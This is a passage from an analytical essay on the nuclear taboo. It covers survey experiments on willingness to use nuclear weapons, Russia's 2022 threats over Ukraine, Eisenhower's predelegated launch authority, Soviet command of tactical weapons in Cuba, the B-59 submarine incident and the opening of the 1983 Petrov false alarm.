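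A third group considered a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians. According to War on the Rocks, this was the only air strike that respondents liked less than the ground war. Yet for each strike, at least 59% said they would support a president who ordered it, even if they would have chosen differently. Sagan told a Harvard audience that approval was hardly lower for two million deaths than for 100,000 (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). A president thinking about the reaction at home would care more about approval after a strike than about what people would have chosen.

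Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared them with British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, while the French and Americans were in between, at about the same level. In all four countries, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose.

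Support is much lower in other scenarios. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Japanese, South Korean and American respondents for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in response to a nuclear attack. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that support also falls when researchers first remind people of international law or of what nuclear weapons do to their victims.

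### How the numbers and the options change the answer

In the Iran vignette, using the bomb would save a large number of American lives and end the war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested how much people's responses depend on the number of deaths. In September and October 2024, 2,957 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read versions of the vignette. Expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, but one version gave no figure and mentioned only political opposition to the war. About half the respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the rest read that it would kill two million.

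When the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, about one respondent in seven chose the bomb. When the figure was 100, more than one in five did. When it was 40,000, half chose the bomb that would kill 100,000 people, and 36% chose the one that would kill two million. When American losses were below 8,000, the number of Iranian dead made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. People seem to compare the two death tolls instead. One respondent wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok."

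Even with 40,000 American lives at stake, support was lower than the 56% that Sagan and Valentino found in 2015 with 20,000 at stake. Opposition may have grown between the two surveys, but the comparison is loose because the 2015 sample was representative and the later one consisted of paid volunteers on an online platform.

Support also varied greatly with temperament. The researchers scored each person on eight questions, including whether they favoured the death penalty, believed in hell, and thought that some people deserve to suffer. Those who gave at least five punitive answers were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as those who gave one or none. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the smaller bomb, but among the most punitive respondents, 47% of each party chose it. The researchers conclude that punitiveness explains most of the party difference.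 This is less clear because some of the questions, on guns, abortion and the border, are close to being questions about party. Such wide variation matters when one person makes the decision, since you can't tell what a leader is like from the country's average opinion.

Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time among the ground war, the smaller bomb and the larger bomb. Among people who had first seen only the larger bomb, support for using either bomb rose from 27.6% to 40%. In this group, 169 respondents who had refused to kill two million people now agreed to kill 100,000. One described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". Adding the larger bomb barely changed overall support among people who had first seen only the smaller one, so the increase came from offering a smaller strike to people who had refused a bigger one.

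A US president chooses from a book of prepared options, which may include limited strikes as well as far larger ones. If presidents react as these respondents did, the planners who choose the options have some influence over whether a president uses nuclear weapons at all. The researchers warn that advisers could steer a leader this way unintentionally.

### A rule in general and a choice in particular

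Americans sound much stricter when asked what the rule should be. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. The figure was the same for people with military training and for the general public. More than half of each group wanted far tighter conditions on any launch than exist now. Among supporters of limits, UMass Amherst reported, 62% would allow nuclear use only in reply to a nuclear strike on Americans, and 44% would require somebody besides the president to authorise it. Carpenter, who directs the lab, thinks the taboo may be getting stronger.

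Both sets of answers can be sincere, because people may believe in a rule against bombing cities and still abandon it in a vignette where breaking it would save 20,000 soldiers' lives. Such a norm would do a lot to keep nuclear weapons out of ordinary politics, but less to prevent their use during a long war with heavy losses, which is when a government is most likely to consider it.

### From respondents to leaders

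Critics of these experiments object that a small elite makes nuclear decisions, so public approval of a strike in a vignette reveals little about what a leader would do. Respondents answer in a few minutes and know that nobody will die. In the Iran vignette, the bomb is also certain to save the troops, an assurance nobody could have given Truman in Korea. The vignette leaves out the allies and the wider war that he and Eisenhower worried about.

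Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments with the US public, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and with American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject were also more reluctant, which suggests that some of the public's willingness comes from not having thought about it much. British members of parliament are likewise more averse to nuclear strikes than British citizens.

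But leaders may take account of what the public wants. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers asked 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 British and American government employees to imagine advising their head of government. In one scenario, Iran had defied a nuclear threat and attacked bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing 4,700 troops from the adviser's country. Some participants read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81% would oppose it. Among the American employees, 34% were likely to recommend a nuclear strike when the public opposed it, and 57% when the public supported it. Among the members of parliament, the share rose from 19% to 35%, though with so few of them the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

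The same participants considered how to respond to a North Korean nuclear attack. They were more willing to recommend nuclear weapons in that case, and the opinion polls influenced them less. Public opinion may therefore matter more in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first than in deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. A State Department official had warned of such public pressure in 1948.

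Civil servants answering an online survey are in a very different position from a president speaking to the military, so the experiments are better evidence about the pressures on a leader than about the leader's choice. They do make it hard to believe that public revulsion alone would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb in a costly war. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, concludes that governments need stronger checks on the order to use nuclear weapons. In other work he found Americans surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allied countries. If that is right, a first strike by a friendly government might not provoke the general outrage that could repair the norm afterwards.

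### The autumn of 2022

Russia began making nuclear threats as soon as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argued that such threats weaken the taboo without breaking it, because they make nuclear use seem like something a leader might reasonably consider. She found it somewhat reassuring that the United States did not raise its nuclear alert level and that it postponed a missile test Russia could have seen as a provocation.

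The danger grew in September, when Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines in the north-east and advanced towards Kherson in the south. On 21 September Vladimir Putin called up reservists, promised to defend Russian territory with every means available, and said he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four partly occupied regions of Ukraine to be Russian. In the same speech he said the United States had set a precedent by dropping atomic bombs on Japan.

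Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said on television on 25 September that Washington had privately warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons. On 6 October President Joe Biden told donors that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that he doubted anyone could use a tactical nuclear weapon without causing it. American officials also said repeatedly that they saw no sign of Russia preparing a nuclear strike.

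Later in October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned Western ministers to claim that Ukraine was planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim, and Western officials feared that Russia wanted a pretext for escalation. On 14 November the CIA director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to repeat the American warning. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn.

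India and China also spoke up. On 26 October India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that no side should resort to nuclear weapons. When Xi Jinping met the German chancellor in Beijing on 4 November, he called on the world to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them, but he did not name Russia. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had also told Russia directly not to use them. Outsiders do not know how much weight Putin gave any of this.

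### The 50% estimate and the planned response

The best-known number from the episode is less well documented, because the US government has not published the assessment behind it. In a Harvard lecture, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) says that US agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. The figure reached the public through journalists who had spoken to officials. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in March 2024 that the CIA thought the chance might rise to 50% or higher if Russian lines in the south collapsed and Ukraine seemed about to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward gives the same number in his book *War* (2024).

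Sanger and Bunn give the estimate as conditional on a collapse, but people often repeat it without the condition. The overall risk also depended on how likely a collapse was. If analysts had put that chance at one in five, for example, this route would have contributed 10 percentage points to the overall risk of nuclear use. No one can check the estimate against what happened, because the collapse did not occur.

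Accounts of how the United States would have responded also come largely from journalists and from people outside the US government. According to Woodward, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned Shoigu that after a nuclear strike the United States would reconsider all the limits on its own role in Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2024 that the Americans had threatened to hit Russian targets in Ukraine with conventional weapons, even if the nuclear explosion killed nobody. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, had described a similar response on television in October 2022, including sinking Russia's Black Sea fleet, but he was speaking for himself.

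Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, publicly promised that a nuclear attack on Ukraine would draw a non-nuclear response powerful enough to annihilate the Russian army. President Emmanuel Macron also indicated publicly that France would not respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

If these accounts are right, the reply to the first nuclear use in war since 1945 might have been conventional. One side would then have stayed within Schelling's limit of "none", in the hope that Russia would return to it. But NATO forces would have been attacking Russian troops directly, which every government involved had tried to avoid. Biden's remark about Armageddon suggests that he doubted anyone could control what came next. His officials still had to prepare a measured response, because the alternatives were to do nothing or to reply with nuclear weapons.

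### A norm that held, or a test that never came

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. This may show that the norm held under pressure, or Russia may never have faced a situation in which it would have broken the norm.

Events in 2022 and 2023 suggest that the Russian collapse on which the American estimate depended never happened. On 9 November 2022 Russia announced that it would leave the city of Kherson, and it withdrew its troops across the Dnipro river without a rout. Ukrainian ground forces did not reach Crimea then, and their offensive the following summer stalled well short of it.

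In the years since, Ukraine has done many things that Russia's threats seemed to cover. It attacked Russian troops in the regions Putin had declared Russian, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at their bases in 2025. Zhou (2026), in *Russia's grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons*, also lists drone strikes on Moscow, repeated attacks across Crimea and damage to major refineries. Russia loosened its published conditions for nuclear use in November 2024 but still did not use nuclear weapons. This suggests its real threshold is much higher than its speeches implied.

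A high threshold for using nuclear weapons need not come from a norm. Zhou, a retired Chinese colonel, attributes Russia's restraint to practical problems. Radioactive fallout from a strike in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, could drift into Russia, and Moscow would be bombing land it claims as its own. He also thinks nuclear weapons have rarely helped a nuclear power against an enemy without them. But if Russia wanted to frighten Ukraine into surrender, it would not need a good military target and could choose one far from its border.

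The behaviour of India and China is better evidence that the norm has some force of its own. Neither government had condemned the invasion, and both kept trading with Russia, yet both publicly opposed nuclear use. Russia depended heavily on both countries and had good reason to fear losing them. This fits Paul's theory well, since Russia could expect nuclear use to damage its reputation at a time when it had few other partners. It is not known whether fear of that damage changed any Russian decision, because nobody outside the Kremlin has seen a record of its discussions.

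The threats do not seem to have changed what ordinary Russians think about using nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises a survey experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco on a representative sample of Russians. Approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion. Respondents disapproved to a similar degree whether the imagined conflict was over Crimea or the Baltic states. Smetana and Onderco suspect that Russians had grown more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid of NATO's retaliation, and that these changes cancelled each other out. If they are right, stable opinion depends partly on Russians continuing to believe that NATO would retaliate.

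The war in Ukraine is good evidence that Russia has a high threshold for using nuclear weapons, but poor evidence of what Putin would do if his army were collapsing.

### The norm in late 2026

By late 2026 the world had gone 81 years without nuclear use in war. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the probability of getting through all 81 years would have been about 44%. At 3% a year it would have been about 8%. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Bunn points out that even a chance of one in a thousand each year adds up. Over a century it comes to nearly 10%.

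The record of non-use has also held through new kinds of fighting. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought what Bunn describes as the first large-scale exchange of air combat, missile and drone strikes between two nuclear-armed states. A month later Israel and the United States bombed Iran with conventional weapons, and Bunn's lecture of September 2026 refers to another war with Iran then in progress. The American targets in 2025 included deeply buried nuclear sites, which the United States could attack with very large conventional bombs. By the reasoning of Press and colleagues' respondents, the temptation to use nuclear weapons would be greater if such bombs could not destroy the targets.

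The formal limits that accompany the norm are disappearing. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that nobody is negotiating a replacement. She thinks governments will have to depend more on informal norms for restraint at a time when they seem to be relying more on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's plan to give limited nuclear use a larger place in its guidance also suggests this greater reliance. Woolf suggests that the nuclear-armed states begin with the fairly easy step of reissuing their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained nuclear competition.

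Researchers are still studying whether the war in Ukraine has changed attitudes elsewhere. A project presented in June 2026, *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), repeats pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 respondents in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. In the surveys so far, officers, strategists and legislators resist nuclear use most firmly, but most leaders would not need their consent.

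## Eisenhower's advance orders and the Soviet weapons in Cuba

Even when a leader can order nuclear use without anyone's consent, someone else may make the decision. For much of the Cold War, American presidents allowed a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a new presidential order. This permission covered some situations in which the United States would have used them first. In October 1962, Soviet officers in and around Cuba had nuclear weapons they were able to fire on their own, and historians still disagree about what Moscow had allowed them to do.

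### Permission in advance

Truman gave General Ridgway conditional authority over atomic strikes for a few weeks in 1951, and Eisenhower later made such authority a standing arrangement. Most of what outsiders know about this arrangement comes from the National Security Archive and its analyst William Burr. The Archive is a research group at George Washington University that presses governments to release secret papers.

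The policy began with one sentence in a 1956 National Security Council paper, which let the president decide what authorisation "may be given in advance" (Wellerstein 2020, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*). Eisenhower authorised air defence first. On 18 April 1956 he approved the use of atomic weapons against attacking aircraft, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by the council's secretary. This covered the United States, its territories and the air defence zones off its coasts, and detailed instructions followed in December. The permission mattered a good deal because American war plans involved thousands of nuclear air defence weapons (National Security Archive 2010, *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*).

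On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. These were only guidelines, and the State and Defense Departments had to turn them into orders. Accounts differ on when Eisenhower approved the orders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives late 1959. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, writes that Eisenhower approved a first set in January 1959 and that revisions continued until May 1960. Burr's account draws on papers that were still secret in 1998. It could still be consistent with the 1998 account, because the Joint Chiefs' versions for individual commanders date from about December 1959.

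The Joint Chiefs called the officers who held this power "Authorizing Commanders". These commanders included the heads of the European Command, the Atlantic Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles.

The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a memo from national security adviser McGeorge Bundy to Lyndon Johnson, gives the clearest description of what commanders could do under the advance orders. Johnson had by then approved an updated version of the orders that he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Bundy described four emergencies, including a nuclear attack on the United States through air or space and an imminent missile attack from the sea. In these two cases, commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea without contacting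 the president, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack.

The other two emergencies were a nuclear attack that had reached the United States, and a major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad. In both, a commander had to make every effort to contact the president first. If his own forces were under assault, he had to try only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". If he could not get through, the reply to an attack on the United States was a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. The reply to an assault on forces at sea or abroad was a nuclear strike on the attackers, but not on the Soviet Union itself.

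Bundy traced this difference to Eisenhower's belief that nuclear use was "a very much less serious matter" when the explosion would hit only military forces. Schelling's reasoning implies that such use was just as serious, because it would still break the limit of "none".

In three of Bundy's four emergencies, the first nuclear explosion of the war could have been American. An air defence crew would have been firing at bombers that had not yet dropped anything, and a destroyer captain at a submarine that had not yet launched. The assault on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear either. Burr (2001) gives the example of Soviet-led troops overwhelming American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons. The general in charge of the European Command could then have decided to use nuclear weapons first.

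### What Eisenhower asked for in return

At a meeting in June 1958 Eisenhower objected to the wording, saying that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require "greater delegation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December he insisted that commanders not pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he told the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the orders.

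The orders reflect some of these concerns. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, printed with many passages withheld, required the commander of the Strategic Air Command to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. Before retaliating for an attack on the United States, he needed confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred, and he could strike only the enemy identified as responsible. A February 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

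None of this could physically stop a commander. Eisenhower relied on choosing the right officers and on their reading the orders as he did.

### A dead leader or a mistaken general

Eisenhower took this risk because an enemy could destroy Washington. If only one person can order a nuclear reply, an enemy might escape retaliation by killing him or cutting his communications. An enemy who believes this has a reason to attack the capital first. Letting others order a reply as well removes that reason. It should also put a president under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because his forces can still retaliate if he waits and is killed.

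The drawback of delegating this authority is that more people can start a nuclear war, and they would be deciding when mistakes are most likely. The American orders took effect when there were signs of attack and the president could not be reached in time. But a commander who loses contact with Washington may find it hard to tell whether a bomb has hit the White House or a relay station has failed. He also can't know whether the president is alive and trying to arrange a ceasefire. The risk grows with the number of people who hold the authority. If each of seven commanders independently had a 1% chance of misjudging a severe crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 7%.

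Secrecy made the orders less useful as a deterrent without reducing the risk of a mistake. A promise of retaliation deters an enemy only if he knows about it or suspects it, and Eisenhower hid the instructions from almost everyone. His secretary of state, Dulles, feared that the allies would find out, demand restrictions and perhaps try to expel American forces. The Soviet Union could therefore only guess that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate the risk of a mistake because he did not expect Soviet leaders to take decisions that would destroy their own country. That is a reason to think the orders would rarely take effect, but it does not make a mistake any less likely once they did.

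### From Kennedy to the present

The day before Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorisations, which was in the emergency satchel later called the football. Later that month, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the orders in place. Burr attributes this to Kennedy's reluctance to overturn a major military decision by the general who had commanded the D-Day landings.

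The orders were therefore in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, was one of the men who held the authority then. When his forces went to their highest alert of the Cold War, he sent the instructions to his commanders uncoded, apparently on purpose, although the alert was supposed to be highly secret. This shows the discretion a commander might allow himself in a crisis, though it was not a decision about using nuclear weapons.

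Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in January 1963 that advance authority was "not in the US interest". He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he thought only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he still recommended the updated instructions, code-named "Furtherance", to Johnson. Officials at the briefing on them assumed that if the president was unavailable, the power would go to the vice president and then to McNamara. There was no vice president in 1964, and by law the Speaker of the House came next.

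That autumn the Republican candidate for president, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about the commanders' authority, and Johnson denied that it existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. Historians first wrote about the arrangement in the early 1980s. For about twenty years, the US government gave the public a false account of who could order nuclear use, which is a reason for caution when governments make promises about human control.

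Johnson narrowed the orders only in his last months in office. At a meeting on 14 October 1968, his advisers asked him to change what would happen if the president was dead or missing (minutes in National Security Archive, 1968). The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that this applied no matter which of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

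This is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, in which a conventional assault abroad led only to strikes on the attacking forces. Bundy may have left out a harsher provision, or the advisers may have been describing a war plan that the orders would have triggered. The government still withholds most of the text.

Johnson approved the changes the next day. Commanders could now make a "limited response" against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The second change removed the broadest circumstance in which a general could have decided to use nuclear weapons first. But the orders now also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, and in that respect they were looser than Eisenhower had wanted.

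Much less is known about the system after Richard Nixon inherited it, and the public record does not show whether he altered it. The National Security Archive cites studies by the analyst Bruce Blair indicating that advance authority lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Governments since the 1970s have also made elaborate plans to keep a line of successors alive, and these plans may have replaced advance authority.

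### Locks on the weapons

In the 1960s the United States began to supplement its written restrictions on nuclear use with coded locks known as permissive action links. Analysts had been studying the danger of accidental and unauthorised detonation since at least October 1958, the date of a paper on the subject by Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, where allied troops were close to many of them. Bombers and land-based missiles got coded controls later, but American missile submarines went without them throughout the Cold War.

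Locks protect well against a thief or a rogue pilot. Their effect on advance authority depends on who has the code. If it stays in Washington, a commander with permission to fire cannot do so without receiving it, and an enemy could again stop the force from firing by killing the leaders. If the commander has it, the lock restrains everybody below him but not him. A government that installs locks still has to choose between "always" and "never" when it decides who gets the codes.

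### What General Pliyev was allowed to do

The Soviet Union faced the same choice in Cuba, with far worse communications. In 1962 it secretly shipped the medium-range nuclear missiles that set off the crisis, along with 98 tactical warheads, which American intelligence never detected. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 warheads for land-based cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet force of almost 43,000 troops. Everyone agrees that only Moscow could order the use of the medium-range missiles, so the dispute is about who could order the use of the tactical weapons.

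On 8 September 1962, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the general staff told Pliyev that the Soviet government would decide when his forces went into combat (Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*). A draft from the same day would have let commanders in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons on their own judgement if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. This was very close to American policy at the time, but Malinovsky never signed the draft.

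General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that Malinovsky gave the commanders the same permission orally before they left. Several of the commanders later said the same. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, concluded that Pliyev had no such authority at any time during the crisis. The unsigned draft is firm evidence that Malinovsky considered the idea, and a fair sign that somebody, probably the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, did not approve it. The evidence for the oral permission is thirty-year-old memories, though they come from more than one officer.

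On the evening of 22 October, Soviet leaders met as Kennedy prepared to announce that he had discovered the missiles. *Protocol No 60* (1962), the notes of that session published by the National Security Archive, shows that they considered using tactical but not strategic nuclear weapons if the Americans landed from the air. The order sent to Pliyev that night was more cautious. He was to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the medium-range missiles and the nuclear warheads.

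Kramer reports that on 26 October Pliyev told Moscow he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and apparently asked for authority to prepare the tactical ones for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow allowed neither. The next day, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, prohibited nuclear use from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft "without orders from Moscow". TROSTNIK and PAVLOV were code names for Malinovsky and Pliyev. Kramer dates the ban earlier, to cables of 22 and 25 October. There probably was an earlier ban, since Malinovsky wrote that he was "confirming" one. Whatever commanders had heard in the summer, Pliyev had no permission to use nuclear weapons by the most dangerous days of the crisis.

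Moscow had to trust Pliyev to obey. According to Kramer, the nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical locks, though Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops along the chain of command. The National Security Archive thinks the medium-range missiles did need codes from Moscow, but agrees that commanders could have launched the tactical weapons. On 27 October, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although the rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Khrushchev wrongly believed that Castro had ordered the attack.

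The National Security Archive's editors think Soviet officers would "in all likelihood" have used nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an invasion. Kramer stresses that the safeguards held, but he finds Pliyev's apparent willingness to use the weapons sobering. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes a later remark by Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". The Americans would have landed without knowing the danger, because they had seen Luna launchers in photographs but discounted the possibility that the launchers had nuclear warheads.

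The American Atlantic commander still held Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons in response to a major assault on major US forces. If a Soviet officer had fired a nuclear weapon at the landing beaches and the commander had been unable to reach Kennedy, the commander could have used nuclear weapons against the Soviet troops. The two countries could then have exchanged nuclear strikes without an order from either leader.

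Castro nearly became a third person with some control over the nuclear weapons in Cuba. Khrushchev at first seriously considered giving him command of the nuclear-capable tactical forces. On 26 October Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded. Even after the crisis, the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan proposed training Cubans to take over the weapons still on the island, which included the tactical warheads. He then decided that Moscow could not control Cuba, and on 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer. He had probably made up the law. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

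Kramer argues that the crisis made Moscow more determined to keep every nuclear decision for itself and to fit technical locks to its weapons, especially those abroad. This left the problem of how to retaliate if the leadership were killed, which Soviet engineers later tried to solve with Perimeter.

### The submarine B-59

Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October did not mention torpedoes, though four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba at the start of the month, each with one nuclear torpedo among its ordinary ones. The US Navy did not know this (Burr and Blanton 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). On 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of the four, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal that it should surface. Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on board, said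 they felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel". The crew were also coping with extreme heat and failing equipment. The submarine surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted.

Valentin Savitsky was the submarine's captain, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard. In the popular story, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov refused to consent. The National Interest's *Exposed*, for example, says that the agreement of two officers would normally have been enough, but that Arkhipov, as a third, was "entitled a say". The evidence collected by the National Security Archive (2022) is more complicated.

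| Account | Where the witness was | What he reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, talk in Moscow, 1997 | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights and fired past the submarine. Savitsky was blinded and might have dived, thinking war had begun. | He avoided the nuclear question and his own part in events. |
| Orlov, interviews from the 1990s | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still under water, then calmed down and surfaced. | Others place the crisis after surfacing. |
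| Ryurik Ketov, interview, 2012 | In command of another submarine | On the tower, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him. | He was not there and spoke fifty years later. |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later recollections | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. | Neither saw the exchange with Arkhipov. |

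American deck logs confirm the hunt, the practice charges and the surfacing, but not what happened inside the submarine. The Soviet commanders' own draft report of December 1962 contains nothing about an incident on B-59. It is the account closest to the events, but the commanders wrote it for their superiors and had good reason to leave out a near-disaster.

It is fairly certain that Savitsky briefly thought he was under attack. Arkhipov, who stood beside him, described a captain who "could not even understand what was happening" and who might have taken the gunfire for war. Arkhipov is unlikely to have invented this, because he gave his talk to rebut a newspaper story that he thought defamed the Soviet navy.

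Savitsky probably ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, though this is less certain. Several men reported the order independently of Arkhipov, but they may have heard about it from one another, and they disagree about when it happened. There may have been two outbursts, or some witnesses may have misremembered when a single one occurred. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway and Savitsky could not get down.

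Arkhipov's intervention has the weakest evidence. The detailed version is second-hand, and Arkhipov himself said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the plane had not fired at the submarine. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov looked at what the Americans were doing, understood it, and called the captain back. Ketov described no vote or formal veto.

It is also unclear whether Savitsky would have been breaking orders. Conference material from 2002, reposted on the website Daily Kos (2003), mentions orders that allowed the torpedo's use if the submarine was "hulled", meaning holed by enemy fire, which had not happened on 27 October. The National Security Archive's editors write that a commander could certainly use his weapons in war. If that is right, Savitsky had the authority to fire in a war but was wrong about whether one had started, which is the mistake McNamara feared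 from American commanders. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that the conditions at sea might have led captains to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once, so B-59 may not have been the only case.

These cases complicate the rule that a human must make the initial decision. The decision to use nuclear weapons rested with humans on B-59, in Pliyev's headquarters and among Eisenhower's commanders. But Pranay Vaddi's argument for human control rested on a president's political judgement, and a captain out of touch with Moscow could exercise very little of that. If Savitsky had fired, a human would still have made the initial decision, but Khrushchev would have learned of it only afterwards.

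## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI advice to leaders

The officers on B-59 had too little information to know whether a war had begun. A leader in a modern command post has plenty of information, but most of it comes from machines he cannot check. If that information is wrong, a human may make the initial decision and still start a nuclear war by mistake. The best-known officer to disbelieve a warning from such a machine was on duty near Moscow in September 1983.

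### What Petrov decided

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system. The satellites monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. An alarm sounded, and Petrov's screen showed a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

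Soviet leaders had reason to be nervous that month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was also about to station new American missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

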